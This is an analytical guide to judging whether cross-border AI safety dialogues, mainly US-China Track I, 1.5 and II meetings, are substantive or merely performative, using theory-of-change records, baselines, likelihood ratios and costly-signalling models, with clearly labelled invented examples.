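# How to tell substantive from performative cross-border AI safety dialogue

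## What these dialogues are and what outsiders can see of them

Cross-border AI safety dialogues are meetings at which people from different countries, often rival ones, discuss the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. These dangers include terrorists who use AI to design a biological weapon, AI systems that escape their operators' control, and military software malfunctions that another country mistakes for an attack. The most important meetings are between the United States and China, which lead the world in building advanced AI and do not trust each other with it. Governments hold a few of these meetings, but scientists, retired military officers and former diplomats hold many more in private.

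When a dialogue is held in private, a journalist or funder sees little more than a list of names, a page or two of agreed text, and perhaps a photograph. It is hard to tell from these whether the meeting made anyone safer, and organisers have a strong incentive to make an unproductive meeting sound useful.

### The three tracks

Diplomats sort such meetings into tracks by who takes part. *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy*, from the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), gives the usual definitions. In Track I, governments talk to governments. Track 1.5 mixes officials, who attend in a private capacity, with experts from outside government. Track II includes no serving officials.

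The first official talks on AI between the US and Chinese governments, held in Geneva in May 2024, were Track I. A separate China-US dialogue, which began in 2023 and met for the third time in Beijing in August 2026, is Track 1.5. According to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026), which relays the Chinese state broadcaster, people from Chinese agencies, local authorities and think tanks met Americans from the Asia Society and elsewhere. AI was one item on a broad agenda that included trade and political trust.

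The Track II example comes from Thailand, where American and Chinese experts met unofficially at about the same time as the envoys met in Geneva. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* is an unusually full account because two of the American participants gave interviews beforehand. One was Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and the other was a former senior official who stayed anonymous. Their dialogue series had taken up AI around 2018. In one exercise, the participants represented two invented countries, Green-Land and Blue-Land, after a faulty algorithm had caused one country's weapon to kill the other's pilot. They quickly saw that nobody would believe it was an accident. According to the anonymous official, the exercise moved the Chinese side from broad principles towards the details of testing and accident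 investigation, and the Americans went to Thailand hoping to finish a set of proposed standards.

In practice the tracks overlap, because a participant with no government post may still be passing on a government's view. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, expect people from Chinese institutions to have closer ties to their government, on average, than their American counterparts. This may limit what the Chinese participants can say, and it affects how others interpret their words.

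The Pugwash Conferences, the best-known ancestor of the AI dialogues, had the same imbalance. Guest and colleagues note that Soviet participants had closer ties to their government than the Americans had to theirs. The conferences began in 1957, when scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, to discuss nuclear weapons. They continued for decades as private meetings of people who could take ideas back to their governments.

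### The main AI dialogues

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have the most famous participants. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, convened the first round with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. It met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023, and further rounds followed in Beijing (March 2024), Venice (September 2024) and Shanghai (July 2025). The Safe AI Forum, which takes no money from corporate AI labs, supports the series. Most participants are computer scientists, with some governance scholars and a few former politicians and diplomats.

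Each IDAIS round produced a public statement. The Beijing statement proposed red lines, meaning capabilities or behaviours that nobody should permit in an AI system. In Beijing and Shanghai, the scientists took their text to senior Chinese officials and company executives. So although IDAIS is a scientists' forum, part of its programme looks a good deal like Track 1.5. The Venice signatories also included a senior executive of the Singapore government's media and technology regulator.

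The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a quieter Track II dialogue on AI and national security for seven years. Two American participants, the former officials Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman, discussed it in *From Geneva* (2026), a Brookings podcast. Edelman sees the dialogue's purpose as exploring ideas on which the two countries' policies might overlap, while leaving both governments "total deniability". Hass described its progress as "very jagged", with some meetings seeming to achieve nothing before the dialogue suddenly becomes more productive. If he is right, a single bad meeting is a poor basis for judging it.

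In April 2025, Singapore also hosted a meeting of scientists, the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety. Researchers from universities, companies and public institutes in several countries, including the United States and China, met to work out a common list of research priorities.

The official US-China talks have the thinnest record. They lapsed for two years after Geneva. In May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to restart them, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* in AI Safety in China, the newsletter of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. The two leaders were due to discuss an AI crisis hotline by mid-November 2026, at a summit of Asia-Pacific countries, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

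Concordia AI counts 12 unofficial dialogues between China and the West, a figure cited in the newsletter *ChinaTalk* in September 2026 by Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat and a fellow at the research group GovAI. A May 2024 tally of Track 1.5 and Track II dialogues combined found eight, though the two counts may not cover quite the same kinds of meeting. Also in September 2026, Ruwitch (2026) reported for the American broadcaster NPR, in *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, that there was an informal network of such talks at think tanks and universities.

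The growth is real, but a count of meetings measures only activity. Xiao Qian, who represents the Tsinghua side of the dialogue with Brookings, argued in a September 2026 article for the university's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) that experts in IDAIS and the growing number of Track II dialogues have already discussed many of the technical questions. She thinks the main obstacle now is political. If so, another dialogue on the same technical questions would do little to remove it.

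### Substantive and performative

A dialogue is substantive if it changes what the participants or their institutions know, decide or do, in a way that could lower risk. It is performative if its main effect is to be seen taking place, and everyone behaves afterwards as they would have without it.

Both definitions concern a dialogue's effects, not its participants' motives. A dialogue between sincere scientists is still performative if nobody with power over AI ever acts differently because of it, and a government that only wants a photo opportunity may send an official who learns something. Motives do help predict what will happen, and Kimmel gives several reasons why Washington or Beijing might want to talk without acting. For instance, they might need another item for an otherwise contentious summit document, or hope to look like a responsible power while stalling binding rules.

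"Substantive" and "performative" are the ends of a scale, and one meeting can be partly both. On the Brookings podcast, Hass called the 2024 Geneva meeting "shambolic", saying the two sides had not prepared properly and arrived with different ideas of the agenda. Yet AI Safety in China credits the same meeting with leading to an agreement later that year that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. Both accounts could be true, since a badly run meeting can still start something useful, but the order of events alone doesn't show that this one did.

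Officials and scientists may also want different things from the same dialogue. The former US officials in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) value the talks because they give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Guest and colleagues hope instead for more concern and understanding about AI safety among the people who make decisions about AI, and eventually deeper cooperation between countries. A meeting that showed Washington where China is vulnerable might satisfy a security official but give a safety researcher nothing. Whether it was substantive depends on how Washington used the knowledge, which could calm a false alarm or help plan an attack.

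There is a little evidence on how much the two groups' views differ. Kimmel asked seven former US officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China and six people involved in Track II work on AI safety to rate twelve possible topics for government talks. They scored each topic from 1 to 5 for its value in reducing serious risks and for the chance of meaningful progress. Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of meaningful progress: nuclear risk, and the use of new AI models to find and fix security holes in open-source software. The Track II group was more hopeful about nearly every topic and thought the problems were more urgent.

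The sample was only thirteen people, drawn from one man's professional contacts and their referrals, and all of the officials were American. Still, the pattern is believable, and it matters for anyone reading accounts of a meeting, because a veteran of failed negotiations and an AI researcher could have quite different opinions of how the same meeting went.

### What gets out of the room

Outsiders can often find out who attended a dialogue. The IDAIS signatures show that the chief executive of Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer of large models, backed the Beijing text and that a researcher at the American company Anthropic backed the Venice text. Outsiders can tell from such names whether a dialogue reaches anyone who could act on it, but not whether anyone did.

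Outsiders can also see readouts, the accounts that one side or the organisers publish afterwards. When each side publishes its own, outsiders can learn from the differences. After the September 2026 summit, China announced a "China-US AI Dialogue". The White House called it a dialogue on "Super Intelligence" and maintained that both leaders had agreed to that wording, The Straits Times reported. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) compares the two texts more closely and finds no enforcement or verification mechanism in what the leaders agreed.

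Some meetings also produce a joint statement that participants sign or endorse. Research papers that participants write together and policies that resemble their proposals appear later, sometimes after years. An outsider could learn the most from this later evidence, but it is also the hardest to connect to a particular meeting. All of this material bears on four kinds of signs: how candid participants are in the room, the statements they issue, the follow-up work, and whether the dialogue lasts when relations turn bad.

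Many dialogues operate under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they heard but not say who said it. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) is a briefing guide for a July 2026 dialogue under the Rule. Anyone can read what the participants received beforehand, but their own remarks stay anonymous. The summary of Tsinghua CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* reports that "participants" wanted to build confidence between countries in phases, without identifying them or mentioning whether anyone objected.

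Without the speaker's name, an outsider can't always tell how seriously to take a remark. The anonymous American in the DefenseScoop article recalled a discussion of acceptable error rates for military AI in which a Chinese official proposed a 75 percent safety level and, when the Americans protested, asked whether the cost was one dead American. The American could not be sure whether he was joking. The remark would be alarming from a senior officer but would mean very little from a junior academic with a taste for black humour.

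### Why a closed door proves little

Productive meetings need privacy at least as much as idle ones, so secrecy alone doesn't show that a dialogue is achieving nothing. USIP says privacy lets officials in Track 1.5 talks go beyond their governments' talking points and try out new ideas without fear that their comments will become public. Guest and colleagues warn that outsiders may see unofficial participants as consorting with an adversary, which could damage their careers, and that governments may suspect them of conducting foreign policy without permission. (One of those colleagues, Heide, co-founded the Safe AI Forum and so has a stake in such meetings.) *Topics for Track IIs*, from IAPS, the think tank that also published Guest and colleagues, raises the possibility that talks about advanced AI could spread knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems.

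The two Americans at the Thailand meeting asked DefenseScoop to publish nothing until it was over, to "protect the process", so outsiders would have seen no sign of it that week. Yet the American team had already gone over its plans with Pentagon officials from the policy and emerging-technology offices, and was due to see officials again afterwards to discuss the results. This account rests largely on the participants' own word, and the briefings may not have changed any official's views. But a group that met only for show would be unlikely to arrange them.

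Still, secrecy is not evidence of substance, since organisers can hold an empty meeting in private just as easily. They can also protect speakers while publishing a fair amount. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of four days of off-the-record talks in Beijing, the eighth round of its series, yet the organisers published the names of both delegations and the text they agreed on.

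## First step: state what the dialogue was meant to change

Outsiders can't judge a meeting until they know what it was for, even if the organisers publish the delegates' names and the agreed text. Suppose American and Chinese researchers talk for two days and issue no statement. The meeting failed if its purpose was to show the world that experts in both countries are worried, but the missing statement hardly matters if the purpose was to enable a researcher in Beijing and another in San Francisco to phone each other in an emergency.

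Specialists in unofficial diplomacy use the term "theory of change" for an account of what a dialogue could achieve and how. Many organisers never write one. According to *Track Two Diplomacy at Sixty*, a blog post from the Canadian research centre CIPS, they "trust their gut" and then have trouble measuring whether the dialogue achieved anything.

In *Interactive Conflict Resolution*, Rouhana (2000) found that most academics who ran small workshops for people from societies in conflict left their goals vague or didn't describe them. He had helped run such workshops for Israelis and Palestinians. He separates what happens in the room, how it changes the participants, and how they then change the conflict outside. A dialogue can fail at either of the last two steps. For instance, a session on testing AI systems might convince everyone present that a certain test detects dangerous behaviour,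 but reduce no risk because none of them has any say over which tests a company runs.

If the organisers haven't published a theory of change, outsiders can write one from the agenda and the list of participants. They should do this before they look at the results, because in hindsight it is easy to decide that the meeting was meant to produce whatever it produced.

### Five routes to lower risk

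An AI safety dialogue can plausibly lower risk in at least five ways, and each should produce different evidence. The times given here are rough estimates.

A dialogue can correct a false belief about the other side. Guest and colleagues worry that American and Chinese developers might both skip safety measures because each believes the other won't reciprocate. Correcting such a belief matters only if it changes what a developer does. Suppose a safety measure costs a company 4 units and brings it 10 if its rival adopts the same measure, but nothing if the rival doesn't. The measure is worth adopting only if the company thinks its rival is more than 40 percent likely to follow. Even if participants found two dialogues equally eye-opening, one that raised the company's estimate from 20 to 60 percent could change its decision, while one that raised it from 50 to 80 percent would not, because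 the measure was already worth adopting at 50 percent.

The trace of this change is a difference between what participants said about the other side before the meeting and what they say afterwards. It should appear within about three months and be checked again after a year, because people forget. In the workshops that Rouhana helped run, participants could not always apply what they had learned at one meeting to events that happened before the next, particularly when relations between their peoples were bad. *Track 2 Dialogues* (Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar, 2023), an evidence review for USIP, cites studies in which participants' attitudes improved but reversed after they went home.

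Contact can also make opinions worse. For *Rethinking Track Two Diplomacy* (2005), a study of unofficial security talks in the Middle East and South Asia, Kaye interviewed an Israeli who left a meeting with a Syrian convinced that nobody could bridge the gap between their countries. He had not thought so beforehand. If he was right, he learned something useful, but anyone who counts only warmer feelings as success would miss it.

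Agreeing on a technical fact is a more modest aim. Two groups of scientists might settle whether a particular test reliably shows that a model can help someone design a pathogen. This requires little trust, because each group can repeat the other's experiment. Guest and colleagues also suggest glossaries of key AI safety terms, and think compiling one could itself be a basis for cooperation. A glossary or a joint paper should appear in roughly six to eighteen months. Either counts for more if the two sides disagreed about the point before they met.

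A third route is to work out a measure that governments could adopt, such as a procedure for warning each other about an accident. Unofficial participants can settle the wording without committing anyone. Within a year they should have a draft precise enough for an official to use, though adoption could take much longer. A Jordanian told Kaye that a study he wrote with an Israeli in a Track II group eventually influenced the security section of the two countries' peace treaty, though he was judging his own work. Rouhana describes a "latency effect", in which governments dismiss an idea and return to it years later, after leaders or the balance of power have changed, but he admits that such an idea may yield nothing. So after a year, an outsider can learn a lot from the absence of a draft but very little from the absence of government action.

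Dialogues can also build contacts that people could use in a crisis. Kaye gives two examples of people using such contacts, though neither did so in a crisis. An Israeli participant told her that senior politicians used relationships from Track II groups to pass messages and clarify points, especially with the Palestinians. Another Israeli used his Jordanian contacts to arrange meetings between Benjamin Netanyahu, who was not yet prime minister, and Jordanian officials including Crown Prince Hassan.

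A crisis contact is the hardest of the five for outsiders to see, because it might exist from the first evening and go unused for ten years. Outsiders can check whether the same people keep attending and whether they go to each other's conferences. The organisers can run a better test by having one participant send another an unexpected question on a Sunday and timing the reply. They should repeat this every year or so, since people change jobs.

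Finally, a dialogue can make it common knowledge that both sides are worried: each knows the other is worried, knows that the other knows this, and so on. An American company may already know that a Chinese company fears losing control of its systems. But if it thinks the Chinese company doesn't know that Americans share the fear, it will expect the Chinese company to race ahead, and may race ahead too. Guest and colleagues think a published readout could create this common knowledge. The readout should come out within days of the meeting, and people who weren't there should begin to cite it within about six months.

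Publication creates common knowledge, but a crisis contact may depend on nobody drawing attention to it. A meeting that tries to establish both could easily do one badly, so the organisers should say which takes priority.

### Tools from the study of unofficial diplomacy

Kaye describes three functions of Track II dialogues, which mostly happen in sequence. The first is socialization, in which a small group of influential people learn new ideas about security and about how the other side sees its own situation. The second is filtering, in which people adapt those ideas to their own country or region and win support for them beyond the original group. The third is transmission, in which the ideas change official policy.

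She looks for different evidence of each. Socialization has worked if a country has people who understand arms control and didn't before. Signs of filtering include joint papers, new institutes, debates in parliament or the press, and projects that local people start themselves. Evidence of transmission would be a new military doctrine, a smaller defence budget or an arms control agreement. When she wrote, South Asia had made some progress with filtering and the Middle East had made less. Neither region had reached full transmission, although some ideas from unofficial talks had gone into the confidence-building measures in the India-Pakistan peace process.

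Most of the dialogues she studied began with outsiders, often Western, teaching ideas from the Cold War. American and Chinese AI researchers don't have that teacher-pupil relationship, so filtering will look different for them. Filtering still matters because officials in Beijing and Washington are unlikely to support a safety proposal they regard as the other country's.

Kaye thinks the literature on Track II overstates its impact. She particularly doubts that dialogue resolves conflicts by teaching enemies to see each other as human. France and Germany, the usual example, began to cooperate after the Second World War because the French judged it in their national interest. Friendlier feelings came after decades of cooperation. If the same is true of AI, participants' warm words about each other are weak evidence that a dialogue worked, and a change in what they think cooperation is worth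 would be much better evidence.

The overstatement could arise because much of the writing comes from people who run dialogues. Rouhana warns that they have psychological and practical reasons to overestimate their influence. *The Evaluation of Conflict Resolution Interventions* (2022) asks whether worries about funding and legitimacy have made it unacceptable in the field's culture to admit that a project went badly. It also notes that success has no clear definition.

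In *Changing the Debate about "Success" in Conflict Resolution Efforts* (2001), D'Estrée, Fast and colleagues tried to provide a common framework for discussing success, and they favour evaluating a process against its own goals. This is fairer than blaming a scientists' workshop for failing to produce a treaty, but it also lets organisers succeed by setting easy goals. A dialogue whose only goal is "to continue the conversation" succeeds if people keep talking. The stated goal of an AI safety dialogue therefore has to include how the dialogue is meant to reduce risk.

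*Best Practices in the Measurement and Evaluation of Track Two Dialogues*, an article in *International Negotiation*, proposes a "Reflective Practice Model". It starts from the difficulty of devising a standard test when every dialogue is different and people evaluate them for different reasons, such as measuring value for money or finding out whether a facilitation technique works. Evaluators can use the model to take a single snapshot of a dialogue, or a series to observe change. A series would suit a long-running dialogue with uneven progress, like the one between Brookings and Tsinghua.

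*Guide for Evaluation of Facilitated Dialogues* (Krasovska and Kyselova, 2026) helps evaluators decide where to look for change at each stage. It was written for a project in Ukraine, where a first draft was piloted on five dialogues in 2025. The guide distinguishes the quality of the process, the initial results and the long-term results, and covers participants, their organisations and communities, and national institutions. Krasovska and Kyselova don't normally expect changes beyond the participants during or straight after a meeting. For AI dialogues, this means checking the participants after a few months, then their companies and institutes, and finally government policy. Krasovska and Kyselova warn that tracking results three or four years after a dialogue is rather difficult, so 36 months is a sensible time for a final check.

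### Additionality and the baseline

A result can appear on schedule even if the dialogue did nothing to cause it. Additionality is the part of a result that would not have happened without the dialogue.

Israelis and Palestinians held hundreds of unofficial meetings before Israel opened official negotiations with the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) in the 1990s. Herbert Kelman, who ran some of them, argued that his workshops prepared future negotiators, supplied ideas and improved the political atmosphere. His collaborator Rouhana finds no evidence that the meetings pushed the Israeli government to negotiate, and points to strategic causes such as the PLO's weakness after the Gulf War and the fall of the Soviet Union. But he thinks the meetings may have built up a body of supporters, which helped once the government had other reasons to talk.

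Some invented numbers show how large this problem can be. Suppose that two governments have a 15 percent chance of adopting a common form for reporting AI accidents within three years if they don't meet, and a 20 percent chance if they do. The meeting raises the chance by a third, which is a very good result for two days of talk. But if the governments meet and later adopt the form, there is only a one in four chance that the meeting made the difference. They would have adopted it anyway in 15 of every 20 such cases, assuming that the meeting never puts a government off. An organiser who claims credit for the form will therefore usually be wrong, even though the meeting was worth holding.

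Nobody can know such probabilities exactly, but a baseline makes the guesses less arbitrary. Interpeace (2006), a peacebuilding organisation, advises designers of dialogues to put their effort into the initial analysis and to document it, including a baseline. For an AI dialogue, the baseline should record what each participant has already said publicly about the topic, which similar proposals officials are already considering, and who already knows whom. It should also include a forecast of what will happen if the meeting doesn't take place. Outsiders can reconstruct much of this later from dated papers, speeches and policy drafts, but they can't make an unbiased forecast once they know the outcome.

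A dialogue can't be credited with opinions its participants already held. Rouhana observes that many workshop participants saw the enemy as human long before they were invited. Kaye similarly complains about dialogues between people who already agreed. If everyone at an AI safety meeting has signed open letters about AI risk, they will all be worried about AI risk at the end, and an outsider can't learn anything about the meeting from their worry.

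Randomised experiments would deal with this problem, and Fisher and colleagues call them the preferred way to assess changes in participants, but researchers have seldom run them on dialogues. They would be hard to run on a meeting of twenty hand-picked experts. A rough alternative is to follow a few similar people who missed the meeting, perhaps because they couldn't get a visa or had a scheduling conflict. If their opinions shift as much as the participants' do, the cause was probably something in the news.

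### A one-page record for an imagined meeting

Guest and colleagues list better monitoring of AI safety incidents as one measure a dialogue could discuss. An incident occurs when an AI system causes harm or nearly does. Suppose ten Americans and ten Chinese meet for two days to work on how developers report incidents. Beforehand, the organisers could fill in a record like this invented example.

| Entry | What the organisers write |
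|---|---|
| Participants | Staff of AI companies, universities and testing institutes, ten from each country |
| Problem | A developer in one country may repeat an accident that a developer in the other has already had, because neither can read the other's records |
| Main route | Work out a measure governments could adopt: a short incident form with the same fields in English and Chinese |
| Second route | Build a contact usable in a crisis: one person in each country who will answer questions about an incident |
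| Baseline | Four participants' organisations keep incident records, and their forms have three fields in common. No participant has ever told anyone in the other country about an incident |
| Forecast | Chance that official bodies in both countries adopt a common form within 36 months: 15 percent without the meeting, 20 percent with it |
| Trace at 3 months | A draft form in both languages. Six participants have shown it to whoever decides how their organisation records incidents. Each contact has answered a test message within a day |
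| Trace at 12 months | At least one organisation in each country has tried the form on a real or rehearsed incident and suggested corrections. Both contacts still reply, or have handed over to a successor |
| Trace at 36 months | An official body in each country uses the form or a recognisable part of it, or a developer has fixed a fault after reading a report from the other country |
| What counts as failure | No draft in both languages by month 3, or no trial in one of the two countries by month 12 |
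| Other possible causes | The governments design their own form for a crisis hotline, or a serious accident makes every developer start reporting |
| Unplanned results | Blank until after the meeting |

The hotline entry is realistic because the two governments already plan to discuss a hotline. If officials produce their own incident form, someone will have to compare it with the participants' draft before crediting the meeting with influencing it.

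The fixed fault is the best evidence of lower risk among the entries, because two governments can adopt a form and then never use it. The blank entry is for unexpected results, which Krasovska and Kyselova find can matter more than the planned ones. If two participants discovered over dinner that their companies' systems share a dangerous flaw, the meeting would not be a failure just because the form was late.

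Organisers may not want to publish this record, particularly the part about failure, but they could give a dated copy to their funder and release it later without names. An outsider with only the agenda and the participant list can still fill in the problem, the likely route and some of the baseline, but not the test messages.

### When the effects are slow and diffuse

Many people who run dialogues would say that this kind of record misunderstands how unofficial diplomacy works. Rouhana makes a good case that ideas spread through conversations and articles nobody can trace, combine with ideas from other meetings, and may lie unused until politics changes. He considers the effect of any one workshop on a conflict too diffuse for standard research methods. If hundreds of meetings together made Israelis more willing to accept talks with the PLO, most of those meetings would probably have shown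 no results at 36 months.

Sometimes the meeting itself is an achievement. Israeli law once banned Israelis from meeting PLO representatives, and Rouhana thinks workshops that brought the two together helped make negotiation respectable. In such cases, being seen to talk may reduce the danger a little. This argument is weaker for AI dialogues between the United States and China, because official talks and plenty of unofficial ones already exist, so one more does little to make contact acceptable.

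The rest of the objection holds for proving that a dialogue succeeded, but mostly not for detecting that it failed. Rouhana himself says that the difficulty of showing cause and effect should not become an excuse for dismissing the question. In his account, participants have to learn something, remember it when they get home, and use it. Even slow, indirect influence has to start with a participant taking something away from the meeting. Organisers can ask participants a year later what they learned and whom they told. If they learned little and told nobody, there is no reason to wait another ten years for an effect.

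Even if the participants learned something and passed it on, the organisers can't claim on that basis to have made anyone safer. At 36 months, it may be that nobody knows yet whether they did, and funders should be willing to hear that. Funders should be less patient with organisers who protect themselves by promising only what was going to happen anyway. They can check for this using the forecast in the record. If the organisers thought a result was 90 percent likely without the meeting, then getting that result is almost no evidence that the meeting made a difference.

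## Second step: work out how much a sign can prove

A joint statement on the dangers of advanced AI is evidence that a dialogue had substance only to the extent that an empty meeting would have been less likely than a substantive one to produce it. The delegates at an empty meeting would probably have published one too, since they can write two pages of agreeable text in an evening and everybody wants something to bring home.

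### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how much a sign can prove. It is the probability of seeing the sign if the dialogue is substantive, divided by the probability of seeing it if the dialogue is performative. A sign with a ratio of 1 is not evidence either way. Higher ratios are stronger evidence of substance, and a ratio below 1 is evidence against it.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, is easiest to use with odds. The odds here are the chance that the dialogue is substantive divided by the chance that it is performative, so a 30 percent chance means odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. The rule is then a single multiplication:

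odds after the sign = odds before the sign × likelihood ratio

To turn the new odds back into a probability, divide them by themselves plus one.

Suppose an outsider thinks a dialogue has a 30 percent chance of being substantive and looks for two signs: a joint statement and a shared technical exercise, such as laboratories in both countries running the same safety test and comparing results. The probabilities below are illustrative guesses.

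| What the outsider sees | Probability if substantive | Probability if performative | Likelihood ratio | New chance that the dialogue is substantive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A joint statement | 90% | 80% | 1.13 | 33% |
| No joint statement | 10% | 20% | 0.5 | 18% |
| A shared technical exercise | 40% | 5% | 8 | 77% |
| No shared technical exercise | 60% | 95% | 0.63 | 21% |

The joint statement barely changes the odds that a dialogue is substantive, because both substantive and performative dialogues nearly always produce one. The exercise multiplies those odds by eight, from 0.43 to 3.4. Its absence lowers them much less, since 60 percent of the substantive dialogues in this example never run one. They may be working on something else, such as crisis contacts.

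A missing statement is slightly stronger evidence that a dialogue is performative than a missing exercise. If nearly every dialogue agrees on a text, failure to agree on one suggests that something went wrong. But these percentages apply only if the participants wanted a statement. If they met only to build crisis contacts, its absence isn't evidence either way.

Nobody has measured these probabilities for AI dialogues, so it helps to know which guess matters most. If performative dialogues run technical exercises 15 percent of the time instead of 5, seeing one raises the outsider's estimate that the dialogue is substantive to only 53 percent, not 77. A ten-point error in the rate for substantive dialogues, 50 percent instead of 40, matters much less, moving the estimate only to 81 percent. So the outsider should spend most of their effort finding out how often dialogues that led nowhere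 have produced the same sign, which is the question organisers are least likely to raise. For public statements from scientists, there is a partial answer. Every IDAIS round produced one, so the existence of a statement can't show which rounds mattered.

The conclusion also depends on the starting guess. Seeing the exercise multiplies the odds by eight, so a sceptic who began at 5 percent should end at about 30, and an optimist who began at 60 should end at 92. Anyone who publishes a verdict on a dialogue should therefore publish their starting guess as well. They also can't simply multiply the ratios of signs that tend to occur together, such as a joint statement and the press conference where the delegates read it out.

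### Why a cost makes a sign informative

The organisers of an empty dialogue would love to show off a technical exercise, but they seldom do, usually because of the cost.

The economist Michael Spence worked out the logic in 1973, using the example of job applicants. An employer can't see which applicants are productive, and asking them doesn't help because, as a lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare points out, they will all say they are good employees. Some applicants are worth a wage of 1 to the employer and the rest are worth 2. A unit of education costs the less productive applicants 1 and the more productive ones 0.5, perhaps because they find studying easier. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A more productive applicant spends 0.75 on education and is left with 1.25, which is more than the 1 they would get without it. A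 less productive applicant would spend 1.5 and be left with 0.5, so they get no education. The employer can then tell the two groups apart, even though education in this model teaches nothing useful.

This works because the same sign costs the two groups different amounts. If 1.5 units of education cost everyone 0.75, everyone would get them and employers would learn nothing from it. A summit in a palace is expensive, but a government that only wants publicity can pay for it as easily as one that wants to prevent accidents. A shared safety test works more like education in Spence's model. A company that already tests its models for dangerous behaviour has the staff and the records, and might need a few weeks to take part. A company that only claims to do such testing would first have to hire the staff and create the records, or let its rivals see that it lacks them.

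*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two ways governments can make their signals credible. They can sink costs by spending money upfront, as when they mobilise troops. Or they can tie their own hands by making a public commitment, so that voters will punish them if they don't follow through. An October 2023 brief from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, gives AI examples of both. A government that spends heavily on facilities for testing AI systems is sinking costs, and one that publicly commits to testing models is tying its hands. CSET adds two kinds of cost, those that come later, such as continuing to account for the use of AI chips in data centres, and those the sender can recover over time, such as investment in models that are easier to interpret.

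In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, explains that tying hands is attractive because a leader who means to keep a promise never suffers the penalty for breaking it, whereas sunk costs hurt honest and dishonest leaders alike. Leaders in Fearon's model also never bluff with either kind of signal. Fearon admits that this is puzzling, because the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model doesn't seem to work in every real case.

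Tying hands also works less well when the promise is to cooperate with a rival. Yoder cites experiments in which the public punished leaders less for breaking assurances than for breaking threats, or didn't punish them at all. Voters tend to dislike concessions to an adversary, so they may not mind when their leader withdraws one. If an American president promised Beijing some restraint in military AI and then broke the promise, few Americans would be likely to change their vote. A public promise of restraint may therefore be closer to cheap talk than a public threat is. Allies could punish the president instead, but only if they disapproved, mattered enough to the president, and could credibly walk away.

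### Reassuring a rival

AI safety dialogues are mostly attempts at reassurance, in which each side wants the other to believe it would cooperate if it could do so safely. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) shows that costly signals can provide this reassurance if trustworthy parties are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

Here is a simplified AI version with invented numbers. A company is considering whether to let foreign researchers examine one of its models, and thinks there is a 40 percent chance that their side will reciprocate. If they don't, the company has given away information worth 3 units. If they do, a company that wants lasting cooperation on safety gains 10 units, and a company that only wants a look at its rival's methods gains 2. The first kind of company expects to gain 2.2 units (40 percent of 10, minus 60 percent of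 3), so it makes the offer. The second kind expects to lose 1 unit, so it doesn't. Foreign researchers who receive such an offer can therefore conclude that it probably came from the first kind of company.

A useful gesture has to be risky enough to put off the insincere but not so risky that nobody makes it. If the company stood to lose only 1 unit, perhaps because it was offering an obsolete model, the insincere company would expect a small gain and would make the same offer. If it stood to lose 7, even the sincere company would refuse. There may be times when no available gesture meets both conditions. Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe a long dispute about this among international relations scholars. Some think states without hostile aims should always be able to find such a gesture, while others think states have to assume the worst about each other.

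Kydd applies his model to Mikhail Gorbachev's efforts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War. Gorbachev announced in December 1988 that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by half a million troops, without waiting for NATO to do the same. A leader planning to attack Western Europe would have found it hard to make such a cut.

Yoder gives several reasons to expect reassurance to be harder than making a credible threat, and two of them apply to AI. One is that a rising country has good reason to cooperate while it is still weak, whatever it plans to do later. He thinks this is why Americans found China's intentions so hard to read in the early 2000s. Similarly, a country that is behind in AI would gain from a slowdown even if it had no interest in safety, so its proposal for one is weaker evidence of concern than the same proposal from the leading country.

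The receiver also may not know which issue motivated a friendly act. If Beijing offers to cooperate on testing AI models, it may be worried about accidents, or it may hope for looser American controls on chip exports. An outsider could check whether the cooperation continues after Washington has refused to discuss chips, though that may take years to observe.

These difficulties also explain why an outsider shouldn't read too much into the absence of a costly sign, since sincere participants often can't offer one. A Chinese scientist who would gladly share test results may need permission that nobody will give, and an American company may fear being accused of helping a competitor.

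### When cheap talk carries information

Most of what happens at a dialogue is talk, which requires no sacrifice from the speaker. If sacrifice were the only source of credibility, participants could learn just as much by staying home and watching what the other side builds.

A statement that takes no effort or sacrifice to make can still be believable when a liar would suffer from being believed. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, gives the example of a job applicant who claims to have many hours of flying experience. If the better-paid job is a pilot's, an applicant who lies may end up flying an aircraft they can't control. Applicants want to avoid a crash as much as the airline does, so the airline can learn something from what they say.

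In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel worked out how much a person can communicate this way when their interests only partly match the listener's. The simplest case of their model fits a conversation in which a Chinese engineer has found an AI flaw that also affects an American company's systems. She knows how severe it is on a scale from 0 to 1, but the Americans consider every value equally likely. She can send them any message without effort or penalty, and they then decide how strongly to respond, on the same scale.

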